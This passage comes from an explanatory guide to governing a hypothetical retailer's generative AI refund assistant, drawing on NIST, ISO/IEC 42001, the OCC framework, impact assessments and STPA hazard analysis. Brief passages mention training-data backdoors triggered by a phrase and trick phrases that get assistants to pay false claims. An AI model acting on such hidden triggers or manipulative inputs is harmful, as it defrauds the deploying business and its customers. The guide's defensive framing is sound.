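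Air Canada lost a negligent misrepresentation claim because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. A deployer should therefore be better able to defend such a claim if it can show what it checked, when, and who approved the result. NIST's action GV-1.5-003, a policy for keeping the history of tests, would help preserve that evidence.

### The inventory entry and the owner

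NIST suggests that organisations keep an inventory of their generative AI systems. Action GV-1.6-003 lists items to consider including in each entry, besides general information about the model, its governance and its risks.

| Information NIST suggests | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Underlying model, version and form of access | Rented text model, August version, reached over the internet |
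| Origin of the data | Returns policy from the legal team; order records from the sales database |
| Known issues, from internal bug reports or public databases | Sometimes confuses the order date with the delivery date |
| Human oversight roles | Head of customer service owns the system; shift leaders can pause refunds |
| Special rights or sensitive data | Names, addresses and payment details |

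The inventory is meant to help an organisation keep track of what it runs. If the developer announces a serious flaw in the August version, the retailer can look up which of its systems use that version. Without the entry, it would have to ask every department and rely on staff to remember.

NIST asks for the entry to list oversight roles, but naming a single owner is stricter and probably better, because each member of a group can leave a warning for another to answer. The retailer chooses the head of customer service, who will hear from angry customers and has the authority to pause the system. The owner's tasks include comparing the assistant's answers with the returns policy whenever either changes. Three days after Moffatt emailed a screenshot, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". An owner who compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's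 policy could have found the contradiction before a customer relied on it.

Companies also have to divide responsibility among themselves. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each organisation take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information and ability, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. The guidance is mainly for developers, but the principle also applies to a retailer using the model. Only the developer knows how it trained the model, but the retailer can judge far better which mistakes would trigger a refund.

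Generative AI embedded in other software, such as a writing aid in a word processor, may not need a full inventory entry, and action GV-1.6-002 lets an organisation define exemptions for it. Exemptions should be written down so that somebody has to decide on them. Otherwise, a software update could add an assistant that reads customers' emails, and nobody would notice that the inventory was incomplete.

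### Comparing the system with the risk tolerance

Before anyone tests the assistant, the retailer's directors decide what risks they would accept. They set a limit of $15,000 a month on losses from wrong refunds, and they don't allow the assistant to ever show one customer another customer's address.

The first version of the proposal exceeds the acceptable financial loss, because without safeguards the expected loss is $40,000 a month. Limiting the size of refunds reduces it to $10,000, which is acceptable. The rule against exposing addresses is harder to meet. If the assistant exposed an address in one conversation out of 100,000, that would happen about once a month at this retailer, and a test of ordinary length would probably miss it. The engineers therefore remove the assistant's access to addresses. A ban on one outcome can be realistic when the organisation can remove its cause, although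 NIST warns against trying to prevent every incident.

A tolerance can also go out of date. The directors might have approved a generous one when the assistant only drafted messages for employees, then forgotten to review it when the assistant began to pay out money. Under action GV-1.3-006, organisations should re-evaluate their tolerances to account for unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already occurring. The action also includes other reasons for caution, such as an immature safety culture and a lack of knowledge about how a system performs over the long term. Both probably apply to a retailer with its first agent.

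### The decision to release or refuse

Action GV-1.3-002 calls for minimum thresholds that a system must meet before release, as part of a "go/no-go" decision. The thresholds need to be written down before the results come in. Otherwise, a team that sees disappointing results a week before launch may decide that they are good enough. NIST supplies no numbers, so the retailer has to work out its own.

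At an average of $50 each, $15,000 covers 300 wrong refunds, or 0.3% of conversations. Finding no wrong refunds in 200 realistic test conversations would be only weak evidence that the assistant stays within that limit. An assistant that issued wrong refunds in 1% of conversations, more than three times the permitted rate, would still pass this test about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, the team would need about 1,000 test conversations without a wrong refund. But an assistant with the expected error rate of 0.2%, which is acceptable, would pass that test only about 14% of the time. The retailer could run a much longer test that permits a few errors, or it could lower the refund limit. If a lower limit reduced the average wrong refund to $25, the permitted rate would double to 0.6%, and about 500 conversations without a wrong refund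 would be enough.

The reviewers could also approve the assistant for 5% of conversations and decide about the rest later. At 5,000 conversations a month, even a 1% error rate would cost only $2,500, and the retailer would learn how the assistant performs with real customers.

Barrett and colleagues want developers of the most capable models to make go/no-go decisions before major stages or investments, not only at release. The retailer could do the same by holding its first review before it signs a contract with a supplier. Rejecting a project is much easier at that point than after a year of work and an announcement to customers.

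### The plan to stop

Approving a system can turn out to be a mistake, so action GV-1.3-007 is to make a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Without a plan, employees may notice a serious problem and then spend days finding out who is allowed to switch the system off. A useful plan names the people who can stop the system without asking permission, the signs that should prompt them to stop it, and the steps they take.

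The retailer's risk tolerance determines how quickly the plan has to work. If a refund trick spreads on a forum, the monthly loss with the limit in place rises from $10,000 to $50,000, or about $1,333 more a day. The tolerance leaves $5,000 a month to spare, so the retailer has less than four days to notice the problem and stop it. The plan cannot reliably meet that deadline if only a committee that meets once a month can halt the assistant.

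AI RMF 1.0, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, says that development and deployment should stop "in a safe manner" when risks are unacceptable. For the retailer, this means pausing the assistant's refunds while it continues to answer questions, and sending customers who are owed money to an employee. The retailer has to keep enough employees who can process refunds by hand. It should also rehearse the pause on a quiet day, in case it doesn't work.

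### Building, challenging and auditing

The people who built the assistant know it best, so their evidence is essential. But they also want it to succeed, so someone else should decide whether that evidence is sufficient. Many organisations therefore separate three jobs. Builders design and test the system. Challengers, who may come from the risk, legal or security departments, look for weaknesses in the builders' case and can refuse approval. Auditors check afterwards whether both groups followed the rules, and report to the directors.

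NIST does not prescribe this exact arrangement, but two of its actions support it. GV-3.2-001 calls for independent evaluations whose type and robustness match the risks. This guards against builders approving their own work and against token reviews of dangerous systems. GV-4.1-003 calls for oversight by functions such as senior leadership, legal, compliance and internal evaluation, from when the problem is first formulated until the system is retired. If the lawyers first see the refund assistant in the final week before launch, they can object to the wording of a disclaimer, but it is late to ask whether the assistant should pay refunds at all.

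Auditors also need some independence from the challengers. An auditor who helped choose the 0.3% threshold would later have to judge whether their own choice was sensible. The furniture shop may have only six people, too few for three departments. Instead, one employee could set up the assistant, another could try to trick it into paying a false claim, and the shop's outside accountant could review the refunds once a year.

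Separate job titles do not guarantee independent judgment. If the builders and the challengers both rely on the supplier's description of the model, they will share its errors. At least one challenger should look at raw conversations. For higher-risk uses, the organisation may also need an outside evaluator.

All of these arrangements can fail if the person who knows about a problem works for someone who wants to hide it. In action GV-2.1-005, NIST therefore recommends mechanisms to protect whistleblowers who report, on reasonable belief, that the organisation is breaking relevant laws, has already caused harm, or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. NIST links the action to weapons information and to dangerous, violent or hateful content, so it seems to have had serious harms in mind.

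The requirement for well-substantiated evidence makes sense for public accusations, but it sets a high bar for a first internal warning. An employee who has seen two alarming transcripts cannot prove a pattern and may lack access to the records needed to do so. The organisation needs to hear from that employee while the problem is still small. A retailer could reasonably protect any honest internal report and let investigators determine whether it is correct.

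### The working cycle of ISO/IEC 42001

The assistant has gone through governance once so far, but ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to repeat the process. The contents of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) list planning and operation, followed by internal audit (clause 9.2), management review (9.3), and nonconformity and corrective action (10.2). A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement.

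In one cycle at the retailer, the directors might adopt a policy that no system may pay out money before it passes a review. During planning, staff would assess the risks and possible impacts of each proposal and choose safeguards. They would then operate the approved systems, repeat the assessments and keep the results. An internal auditor might later compare the inventory with the payment records and find that a loyalty-points assistant went live three weeks before its approval.

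Someone could fix this by approving the assistant retrospectively. In the management review, managers ask why it happened and learn that approvals were taking six weeks and the marketing team had a sale to prepare for. The corrective action is to speed up simple reviews and have the payment software reject any system without an approval number. At the next audit, the auditor checks whether these changes worked.

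The same distinction applies to Air Canada, which told Moffatt it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Updating that one answer would help the next bereaved customer, but to protect everyone else the airline would also have to find out why the chatbot and the website disagreed, and which other answers were wrong for the same reason.

IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from an association of privacy professionals, points out that the standard requires an organisation to measure the performance of its management system but lets it decide what to measure. A retailer could count how many employees had completed their training and never count wrong refunds, which would tell its directors very little about harm. The Profile's actions are more specific, so they give auditors something definite to look for. GV-1.5-002, for example, calls for reviews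 after incidents to identify gaps in the response.

### Generative AI in the organisation's risk register

The directors also have to worry about fires, fraud and unpaid invoices. If the AI team reports its risks on a separate scale, the directors cannot tell whether to spend the next $50,000 on the refund assistant or the warehouse roof. An organisation can address this by listing AI risks with its other risks in one risk register, which records the likelihood, impact, owner and planned response for each.

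On 22 October 2026, NIST published a draft revision of its Special Publication 800-221, on managing technology risks as part of enterprise risk. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among those risks, alongside cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains and others. The draft promotes combining information from all of them and expressing it in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with other business risks. The draft itself, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), explains how lower-level risk registers feed into an enterprise risk profile. Comments were due by 7 December, so the details may still change. NIST had already named AI as a type of technology risk in a companion draft.

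Part of the retailer's register might look like this:

| Risk | Chance in a year | Cost if it happens | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund trick goes unnoticed for a month | 20% | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| AI supplier fails for two days in December | 25% | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Flood closes the warehouse | 1% | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Thieves steal customers' card details | 2% | $3 million | $60,000 |

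The supplier's failure has more than six times the expected cost of the refund trick, although the refund trick would probably get more news coverage. Customer service, marketing, purchasing and the warehouse had each recorded a small loss if the model became unavailable. Nobody noticed that all four relied on the same supplier until someone combined their registers.

A register like this measures only losses to the organisation, which is a serious weakness. If the assistant revealed a customer's address to someone dangerous, the register would include only the cost of the lawsuit and the bad publicity. The retailer can record harm to other people in a separate column and keep its absolute rule about addresses, so that nobody can offset that harm against savings elsewhere.

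### Whether committees are worth the delay

People who build AI systems often object that all this produces meetings and forms without making anyone safer, and they are partly right. Suppose the retailer's employees propose 60 uses of generative AI in a year, and a committee that meets monthly can examine five at each meeting. Reviewing them all will take the whole year, and each proposal will get the same attention whether it involves product descriptions or payments. Some employees will give up waiting and use a chatbot on a personal account, and the inventory won't include that use.

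It is better to match the effort to the risk tier, the class of uses that must pass the same checks. NIST says organisations may wish to allocate resources according to the severity and likelihood of harm. Suppose 45 of the 60 proposals are low-risk, such as drafting product descriptions that an employee will edit. Their owners can each complete a short inventory entry and start the same day. Another 12 go to a single independent reviewer. That leaves three for the committee, which can spend four meetings on each.

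Tiers give a team that wants to avoid the committee a reason to describe its project as harmless, so auditors should re-examine a random sample of the low-risk entries. The tier also has to change when the system does. The refund assistant may have belonged in the lowest tier while it only drafted replies, but it no longer did once it could issue refunds.

The retailer can remove another source of delay by requiring prior approval only for changes that increase risk. The owner should be able to immediately lower the refund limit, add a filter or switch the assistant off, and explain the change afterwards. Raising the limit or giving the assistant access to more data should require a new approval.

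## Assessing the intended use: context, impact and hazards

An organisation cannot put a proposal in the right risk tier until it knows what people will do with the system and whom it could harm. NIST places this work under Map, the AI RMF function concerned with context, and expects the results to inform an early decision on whether to go ahead. The hypothetical retailer's refund assistant needs a full assessment because it will pay refunds without human approval. The retailer describes the use, assigns it a tier, assesses its impact on people and traces how it could go wrong.

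### Describing the use

The description starts with a purpose narrow enough to test against. Almost any use would fit "improve customer service". If the purpose is instead "decide refund claims on website orders, and pay the small ones", testers know which conversations to try, and the owner can notice when somebody starts using the assistant for something else.

Customers use the assistant, as do the employees who take over difficult conversations, but it also affects people who never use it. If a thief buys a wardrobe with a stolen card and the assistant refunds the purchase to a different card, the cardholder may struggle to recover the money. Someone who received a wardrobe as a gift may want to return it without the giver finding out.

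Much of the misuse is foreseeable because people have already tried it on human staff. Customers claim that a parcel never arrived, return an old lamp in a new lamp's box, or phone pretending to be somebody else. The retailer's fraud team probably has files on all of these, and spending an afternoon reading them is likely to produce a better list of misuses than a brainstorm among engineers. The list should also include misuse by employees, since one of them could use the assistant to refund a friend.

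The description also has to set limits, because a general-purpose model will attempt nearly any request, whereas a conventional program does only what it was built to do. The assistant may offer an angry customer a discount, or say whether a cracked wardrobe is safe to keep in a child's bedroom, unless the retailer rules out such responses.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of new guidance for US bank examiners, lists limits that work just as well outside banking. Before release and after any material change, a bank may record what the system is and is not for, who or what may use it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person has to review or suspend it. The retailer writes that the assistant may read orders and request refunds, may not alter an order or promise compensation,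 and must hand over any claim that mentions an injury.

### Risk tiers in the OCC framework

The OCC issued this guidance, a framework of sixteen components grouped under six headings, on 4 November 2026. Purpose covers what the system may do, and risk covers the consequences if its output or action is unfit for that purpose. Control covers how to prevent unsafe actions. Oversight covers who monitors the system and who is accountable for it, resilience covers recovery from failures, and assurance covers evidence that the controls still work. The OCC used AI to help prepare the text and expects to revise it regularly.

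The OCC suggests classifying a use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the transfer of agency (how far the power to decide and act passes from people to the system), rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents, because the agent can move money before anyone checks. Morrison Foerster lists other factors a bank could weigh, including whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data are, how broad the system's permissions are and what else depends on the system.

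The framework also includes an illustrative tiering method and tier definitions, which banks are free to adapt. The retailer could apply the same considerations to its own three tiers like this:

| Use | What a failure could do | Who acts on the output | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced model drafts product descriptions | Put a clumsy or wrong sentence in a draft | An employee, who edits it | Low |
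| Assistant answers questions about the returns policy | Mislead a customer, who may rely on the answer | The customer | Middle |
| Assistant pays refunds | Lose money or wrongly refuse a claim | The assistant | High |
| Simple script refunds every order marked "late" | Pay thousands of wrong refunds overnight | The script | High |

The script contains no generative AI at all, and a committee that reviewed only "AI projects" would never see it.

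According to Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, but it gives them an idea of what examiners may ask about. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a wrong payment is an operational risk whether a clerk or an AI agent made it.

The framework covers generative AI, which the regulators' main guidance on models leaves out. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from models that are wrong or misused. The OCC withdrew its 2011 guidance at the same time. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposal for evaluating whole AI systems, points out that a footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's November framework confirms this.

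A bank's conventional credit-scoring model therefore falls under the April guidance, but a generative assistant that explains the score to an applicant does not. The bank still has all its ordinary legal duties to the applicant. Morrison Foerster reports that some principles of model risk management may be instructive for generative systems, so the bank can draw on those too.

### Rating uses by autonomy and impact

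Engineers have proposed a more mechanical way to sort uses. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, rate each use of a language model in engineering work on two scales. They adapted the autonomy scale from the levels that the car industry uses for automated driving. It carries over to refunds fairly easily:

| Autonomy level | Who is in charge | The refund assistant at this level |
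|---|---|---|
| 0, assisted | Human | Improves the wording of an employee's reply |
| 1, guided | Human | Recommends a refund, which an employee must approve |
| 2, supervised | AI, while a person monitors | Pays refunds while a shift leader watches and can intervene |
| 3, fully automated | AI | Pays refunds with nobody watching |

The impact scale has three levels. Low-impact errors are minor or reversible. Medium-impact errors can spread into later steps and affect cost, quality or safety. High-impact errors directly affect the design or behaviour of the product, or involve sensitive data.

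The two ratings together give one of four risk levels, each with its own checks. At minimal risk, staff can use the model under ordinary quality procedures, provided a person checks that the output is plausible. Low risk adds continuous monitoring. Medium risk requires explicit validation before release and a person to confirm the results. High risk requires comprehensive validation, a fallback, and human oversight that remains possible at all times.

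Like the OCC, Otten and colleagues ignore how advanced the model is. Their grid has only twelve combinations, so two departments are more likely to reach the same answer than if each weighed the OCC's longer list of factors. But the grid leaves out how often people use the system, which Otten and colleagues treat separately, as exposure. The grid therefore gives an assistant without safeguards the same rating whether it handles 100 conversations a month or 100,000, although at the error rates assumed earlier it would lose $40 a month in the first case and $40,000 in the second.

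Both schemes also let human oversight lower the rating, which gives teams an incentive to promise it. A team can say that an employee will approve every refund, get a lower tier, and then face fewer checks on whether the employee reads the claims. Srivastava avoids this problem by classing a use by its inherent risk, which is the harm it could do before safeguards are counted. The approver then compares the organisation's tolerance with the residual risk, which is what remains once testers have shown that the safeguards work. Nobody has yet tested Srivastava's full method in practice, as the paper acknowledges, but this part seems right. The retailer should choose the refund assistant's tier on the assumption that the reviewer will catch no errors.

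### An impact assessment step by step

The tier determines how much study a use needs. For the higher tiers, this normally includes an impact assessment, which *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) defines as a structured process for understanding the implications of a proposed AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 requires these assessments. According to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on when and how to carry them out, how to document them and how to connect them with the rest of an organisation's risk management. It is for organisations of any size that develop, supply or use AI.

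*Impact Matters!* (2026) lists the main topics: the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, misuse, effects on the people concerned, and technical information about the system, its data and its algorithm. The retailer could work through them as follows.

The retailer does the first assessment before building anything and repeats the relevant parts whenever the assistant gains a new power. The assessment includes the payment software and the employees who take over conversations, as well as the model.

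Somebody **describing the system and its data** should notice that the order records omit telephone purchases. Customers who order by telephone tend to be older, and the assistant would tell them that their orders don't exist.

The assessment includes a list of uses, most of which comes from the Map work. Unintended use can be entirely innocent, although it is easy to confuse with misuse. For example, a customer might ask the refund assistant how to dismantle a bed.

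**Teams should identify the people affected and talk to some of them.** *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal written for the Council of Europe, recommends checking the list of harms with stakeholders and letting them add to it. The retailer might ask a few customers who use screen readers or write in a second language to review its list. According to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), Microsoft's template also requires the team to name the person who will oversee the system after release and to consider how a system failure would affect each group.

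**The assessment should cover harms from correct behaviour as well as from failures.** Srivastava distinguishes harm that follows a failure from harm that a system causes while working as intended. Suppose the returns policy allows 30 days and the assistant enforces it perfectly. A customer who spent five weeks in hospital gets nothing. Human staff used to make exceptions in such cases, but nobody had written this down. A test for errors would not find the problem, because the assistant is applying the policy correctly.

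Srivastava treats misuse separately, calculating the expected loss as the chance that somebody tries a trick, times the chance that it gets past the safeguards, times the damage. The chance of an attempt is hard to estimate because it depends on the system itself, with more people trying a trick once it works.

The assessment should judge how serious each harm is. The Council of Europe proposal uses scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (how far anyone can put it right). Many customers may be wrongly refused a $200 refund, but the retailer can pay them later. If the assistant tells a stalker what their victim bought, it may harm only one person, but nobody can undo the disclosure. The retailer already records such harms separately from financial losses, as Srivastava advises.

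The retailer chooses measures and a remedy. Because of the hospital case, it lets any customer who disputes a refusal appeal to an employee who is allowed to make exceptions. It then records in the assessment who will provide this remedy and what would trigger a new assessment.

In 2024 there was still no consensus on what such assessments should contain or how to report them, according to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*. The assessments can also miss hazards. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, find that templates and structured brainstorming are good at identifying fairly obvious harms linked to a system's overall purpose, but poor at analysing its parts and how they control one another. At this stage, the retailer knows that a wrong refund would be bad, but not all the ways one could happen.

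### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson and her colleague John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis that treats safety as a matter of control. On this view, accidents happen when people, software and organisations fail to keep a system within safe limits. Analysts work backwards from the losses they want to prevent.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is something that a stakeholder cares about and does not want to happen. The retailer lists three: it pays money it does not owe, a customer does not get money they are owed, or private information reaches the wrong person. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss:

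- H1: The payment system accepts a refund that the customer is not entitled to.
- H2: A valid claim is stuck, and the customer has no way to reach a person.
- H3: A conversation contains another customer's details.

Reversing each hazard gives a constraint. H1, for example, implies that the payment system must accept only refunds to which the customer is entitled. It is useful to check whether anything in the system enforces these constraints, even though they sound obvious.

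**Control structure.** The analysts next draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Control actions run downwards and feedback runs back up. As a table, the retailer's diagram looks like this:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Set the monthly loss limit | Monthly loss report |
| Head of customer service | Sets the refund limit; changes the assistant's instructions | Complaints and sample conversations |
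| Shift leaders | Pause refunds; resume refunds | Running total of refunds |
| Assistant | Requests a refund; refuses a claim; hands over to an employee | Customer's messages, order record, returns policy |
| Payment software | Pays; rejects | Confirmation from the bank |

**Unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analysts ask whether it could be dangerous if it is missing, if it happens in the wrong circumstances, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or goes on too long. Here are some of the answers for two of the actions:

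| Problem | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Assistant requests no refund for a faulty sofa that the customer has returned | H2 |
| Wrong circumstances | Assistant requests a refund for a claim it has already settled | H1 |
| Too early | Assistant requests a refund before the sofa is back | H1 |
| Too late | Assistant requests a refund after the customer's bank has already reversed the charge | H1 |
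| Stops too soon | Shift leader ends a pause before anyone has blocked the trick that caused it | H1 |
| Goes on too long | Shift leader leaves refunds paused over a weekend, and no employee handles valid claims | H2 |

**Causes.** The analysts then look for reasons each of these might happen. For example, the assistant might issue a refund before the sofa is back because the order record shows what left the warehouse but not what returned to it. The assistant has to rely on the customer's word, and so would a more accurate model.

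The double refund can happen without any mistake by the model. If the payment software is slow and the connection times out, the assistant sends the request again, as its instructions require, and both payments may go through.

The analysts also find that the refund limit applies to each payment separately, so a customer who reports ten scratches on a table one at a time can collect ten refunds of $50.

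**Requirements.** Each cause leads to something the retailer can build or change:

- The payment software rejects a refund unless the warehouse has scanned the returned item or an employee has waived the scan.
- It pays each claim number only once, however many times the assistant sends it.
- The refund limit applies to the total paid on an order.
- The payment software checks for a reversed charge before it pays.
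- After a pause for suspected fraud, refunds resume only when somebody has tried the trick again and failed.
- During any pause, an employee on shift handles claims by hand.

The retailer can meet all of these requirements without changing the model. It then has to repeat the analysis, because new safeguards introduce new unsafe actions. If a courier loses the returned sofa, the warehouse never scans it, and an honest customer faces hazard H2. The first requirement therefore includes a waiver, but this gives dishonest customers a reason to try to persuade the employees who can grant it.

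People can still disagree about whether an action breaks a requirement written in plain English. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, turn such requirements into rules that software can check. In their example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. When the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a work meeting and emails colleagues the reason.

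This version of STPA requires that notification emails contain no private information unless the user authorises it. Restated as a rule about data, event details are private from people who are not attending, and the email tool must never receive information that is private from the recipient. A second rule requires the agent to email every attendee immediately after it changes an event. Software outside the agent would check each tool call before it runs, so safety would not depend on the agent following the rules.

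Doshi and colleagues checked the design with Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for ways to break a rule. Alloy quickly found leaks when the rules were left out, but it found none once they were included, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. The result covers only the cases Alloy searched in a simplified model of the agent, and it assumes that the private data have been labelled correctly. The refund rule that every payment needs a return scan or a waiver would be easier to enforce, because nobody has to judge whether a scan exists.

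### Trials of STPA on AI systems

Hong and colleagues tried STPA on a seemingly harmless assistant that recommends walking trails. They used GPT-4o to generate ideas and made the final judgments themselves. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. Some were obvious, such as wrong information, but they say they would not have anticipated others, such as sending walkers to ecologically sensitive areas or out in dangerous conditions.

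They then designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards and looked for weaknesses in them. Their first plan for monitoring was a dashboard, but they found that nothing ensured anyone would look at it regularly, or keep looking after too many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a named person to check in with the operator every month.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to systems with more at stake: an early warning of sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps still applied, but the analysts had to broaden the idea of a loss to include things like privacy and creative diversity. They also found that an AI system's place in the control structure can change. The sepsis alert is meant to advise physicians, but if a hospital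 makes its use mandatory, the alert in effect controls the physician. The same could happen at the retailer if managers give employees lower ratings for overruling the assistant.

Rismani and colleagues also identified a kind of cause that traditional STPA does not usually consider. Retraining, updates or wider use can change what an AI system does faster than people adapt its safeguards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) raises a similar concern about the most advanced models. It requires the system to detect when a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards were designed for, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

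These trials show that analysts can carry out STPA on AI systems and that it reveals problems they had not thought of. None of the trials compared systems built with STPA to systems built without it, so they do not show whether the finished systems cause less harm.

### Labour and imagination

The usual complaint about STPA is that it takes a lot of work. The retailer's table has ten control actions, and asking four questions about each makes 40 questions before anyone looks for causes. Hong and colleagues report that their analysis quickly became unmanageable and that, without technical support, it could feel like a bureaucratic paper exercise. Most software teams also have no one trained in safety engineering. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the effort STPA requires, rather than its value, as the main limit on its use.

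Language models can do some of the work of STPA. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them for the repetitive parts and to track the many documents the method generates. But a tool used to assess safety can introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool and identifies hazards including a report being released with unresolved errors and a doctored system description steering the analysis. Hong and colleagues worry that developers without safety training will accept the model's suggestions and do a shallower analysis.

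The other problem is that analysts can only write down what they think of, and more labour does not solve this. The four questions prompt them to consider a refund that comes too late, but somebody still has to know that a bank can reverse a charge, which a payments clerk would know but an engineer might not. Rismani and colleagues found their causes by brainstorming over the control diagrams, and they say that the types they identified are not exhaustive. STPA also does not estimate how often anything will happen. The retailer learns that a double refund is possible, but it needs tests or payment records to find out whether to expect one a year or one an hour.

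The retailer can reserve STPA for the three proposals a year that reach its committee, and even for those, the analysts can begin with the control actions that move money or reveal personal data. The clerk should take part from the first meeting.

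## Managing suppliers, third-party models and components

The retailer's control diagram covers only its own business, so it leaves out the developer of the rented model, the company that can change the assistant most. The developer can replace the model with a new version, change what it refuses to do, or withdraw it. The retailer also relies on the suppliers of the translation plugin, the payment software and dozens of smaller packages. It cannot manage these companies the way it manages its shift leaders, but it can choose which ones to buy from and on what terms, and plan for one of them failing.

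### Why deployers cannot inspect the model

Most deployers pay for access over the internet to a model that runs on the developer's computers. They don't have the weights or see the training data, and they usually know only what the developer publishes about its tests. Downloading an open model gives them the weights, but nobody can tell from reading billions of weights how the model will handle a claim for damaged furniture.

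Access to the training data would not help much either, because there may be too much of it for people to vet, as NIST notes in section 2.12 of the Generative AI Profile. Somebody could have used that data to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave when a certain phrase appears. Barrett and colleagues warn that removing backdoors may prove intractable, and the retailer could not remove one that the developer can't.

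Buyers rely on benchmark scores, but these also depend on third-party data. According to NIST, commonly used test datasets can contain wrong labels, so a model may be marked wrong for correct answers. A gap of one or two points between models may not reflect a real difference in performance.

Combining components can also make it hard to tell which one caused a fault. Suppose the assistant starts telling customers they have 60 days to return a sofa, when the policy allows 30. The developer may have updated the model, the search software may be fetching last year's policy, or the translation plugin may have garbled a number. Each supplier can test its own product, find nothing wrong and blame the others.

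If five components have changed since the assistant last gave the right answer, and one of them is causing the fault, engineers can find it in at most five attempts by restoring the old versions one at a time. If the fault appears only with a particular mix of old and new versions, there are 32 combinations to consider. Engineers cannot test any combination that includes a model version the developer has withdrawn.

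### Who controls what

Barrett and colleagues' rule, that each organisation should take on the tasks it is best informed and equipped to do, also covers abilities that an organisation has the opportunity to develop. A retailer that could test refund claims but never learns how is still responsible for testing them. Applied to the refund assistant, the rule gives roughly this division:

| Matter | Model developer | Retailer |
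|---|---|---|
| Training data | Selects and filters it | Can only ask about it |
| Model version | Releases and withdraws versions | Chooses among those on offer |
| Customers' conversations | Controls its own copies, within the contract and the law | Decides what to send |
| Returns policy and order records | Has no control over them | Keeps them correct |
| Refunds | Has no part in them | Sets the limits and pays |
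| Harm to a customer | May never hear of it | Has to find it and put it right |

A software firm built the furniture shop's chat assistant on another company's model. The firm knows which model it used and how it wrote the instructions, so the shop should ask the firm most of its questions.

Barrett and colleagues want developers to tell the companies and users that depend on a model about known risk factors and the circumstances that could lead to harm. Developers often do this in a model card, a short document on a model's uses, test results and limits. They may leave details such as security vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors can see those details. That is sensible because attackers also read model cards, but it means a retailer using the model knows less than an auditor would.

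The rule works less well for tasks that need knowledge from both sides. If a trick phrase persuades assistants to pay false claims, the developer may see the phrase in many companies' traffic without knowing that money was lost, while the retailer sees only its own losses. Neither can judge the scale of the problem alone, so they need an agreed way to share what they see.

### Article 53 of the EU AI Act

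The EU AI Act makes part of this exchange a legal duty. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare and update documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. The minimum contents, set out in an annex, include the tasks the developer intended the model for, its acceptable-use rules, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, and the type and origin of the training data.

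The developer must also record how it tested the model and the results, but Article 53 requires it to share that fuller file only with regulators who ask for it. A retailer may therefore learn that a model is weak at arithmetic but not how often it gets sums wrong. Developers can still protect their trade secrets, and the article sets no notice period for changes to a model. It also exempts developers of most models released under free and open-source licences from preparing either set of documents.

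A shop that buys a finished assistant has no claim on the model's developer under this article, because the shop is not building a system. It has to get its information from the firm that built the assistant.

### Checks before purchase

Appendix A.1.3 of the Profile notes that third-party generative AI affects every function of an organisation, including human resources, legal, compliance and IT, so a purchasing department that asks only about price and delivery will miss most of the risk. Action GV-6.1-009 extends the checks to products with embedded generative AI and suggests looking up suppliers in incident and vulnerability databases.

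NIST recommends assessing suppliers by use case (GV-6.1-005). The same supplier may be perfectly good for drafting product descriptions and unfit to decide refunds, so a single "approved" stamp tells staff too little. For the refund assistant, the retailer might ask:

- Which model is inside the product, and has anyone trained it further since its developer tested it?
- Which other companies will receive our customers' messages?
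- How long will you keep this version available, and how will you tell us about a new one?
- What went wrong for your customers in the past year?
- Who answers the telephone on a Saturday in December?

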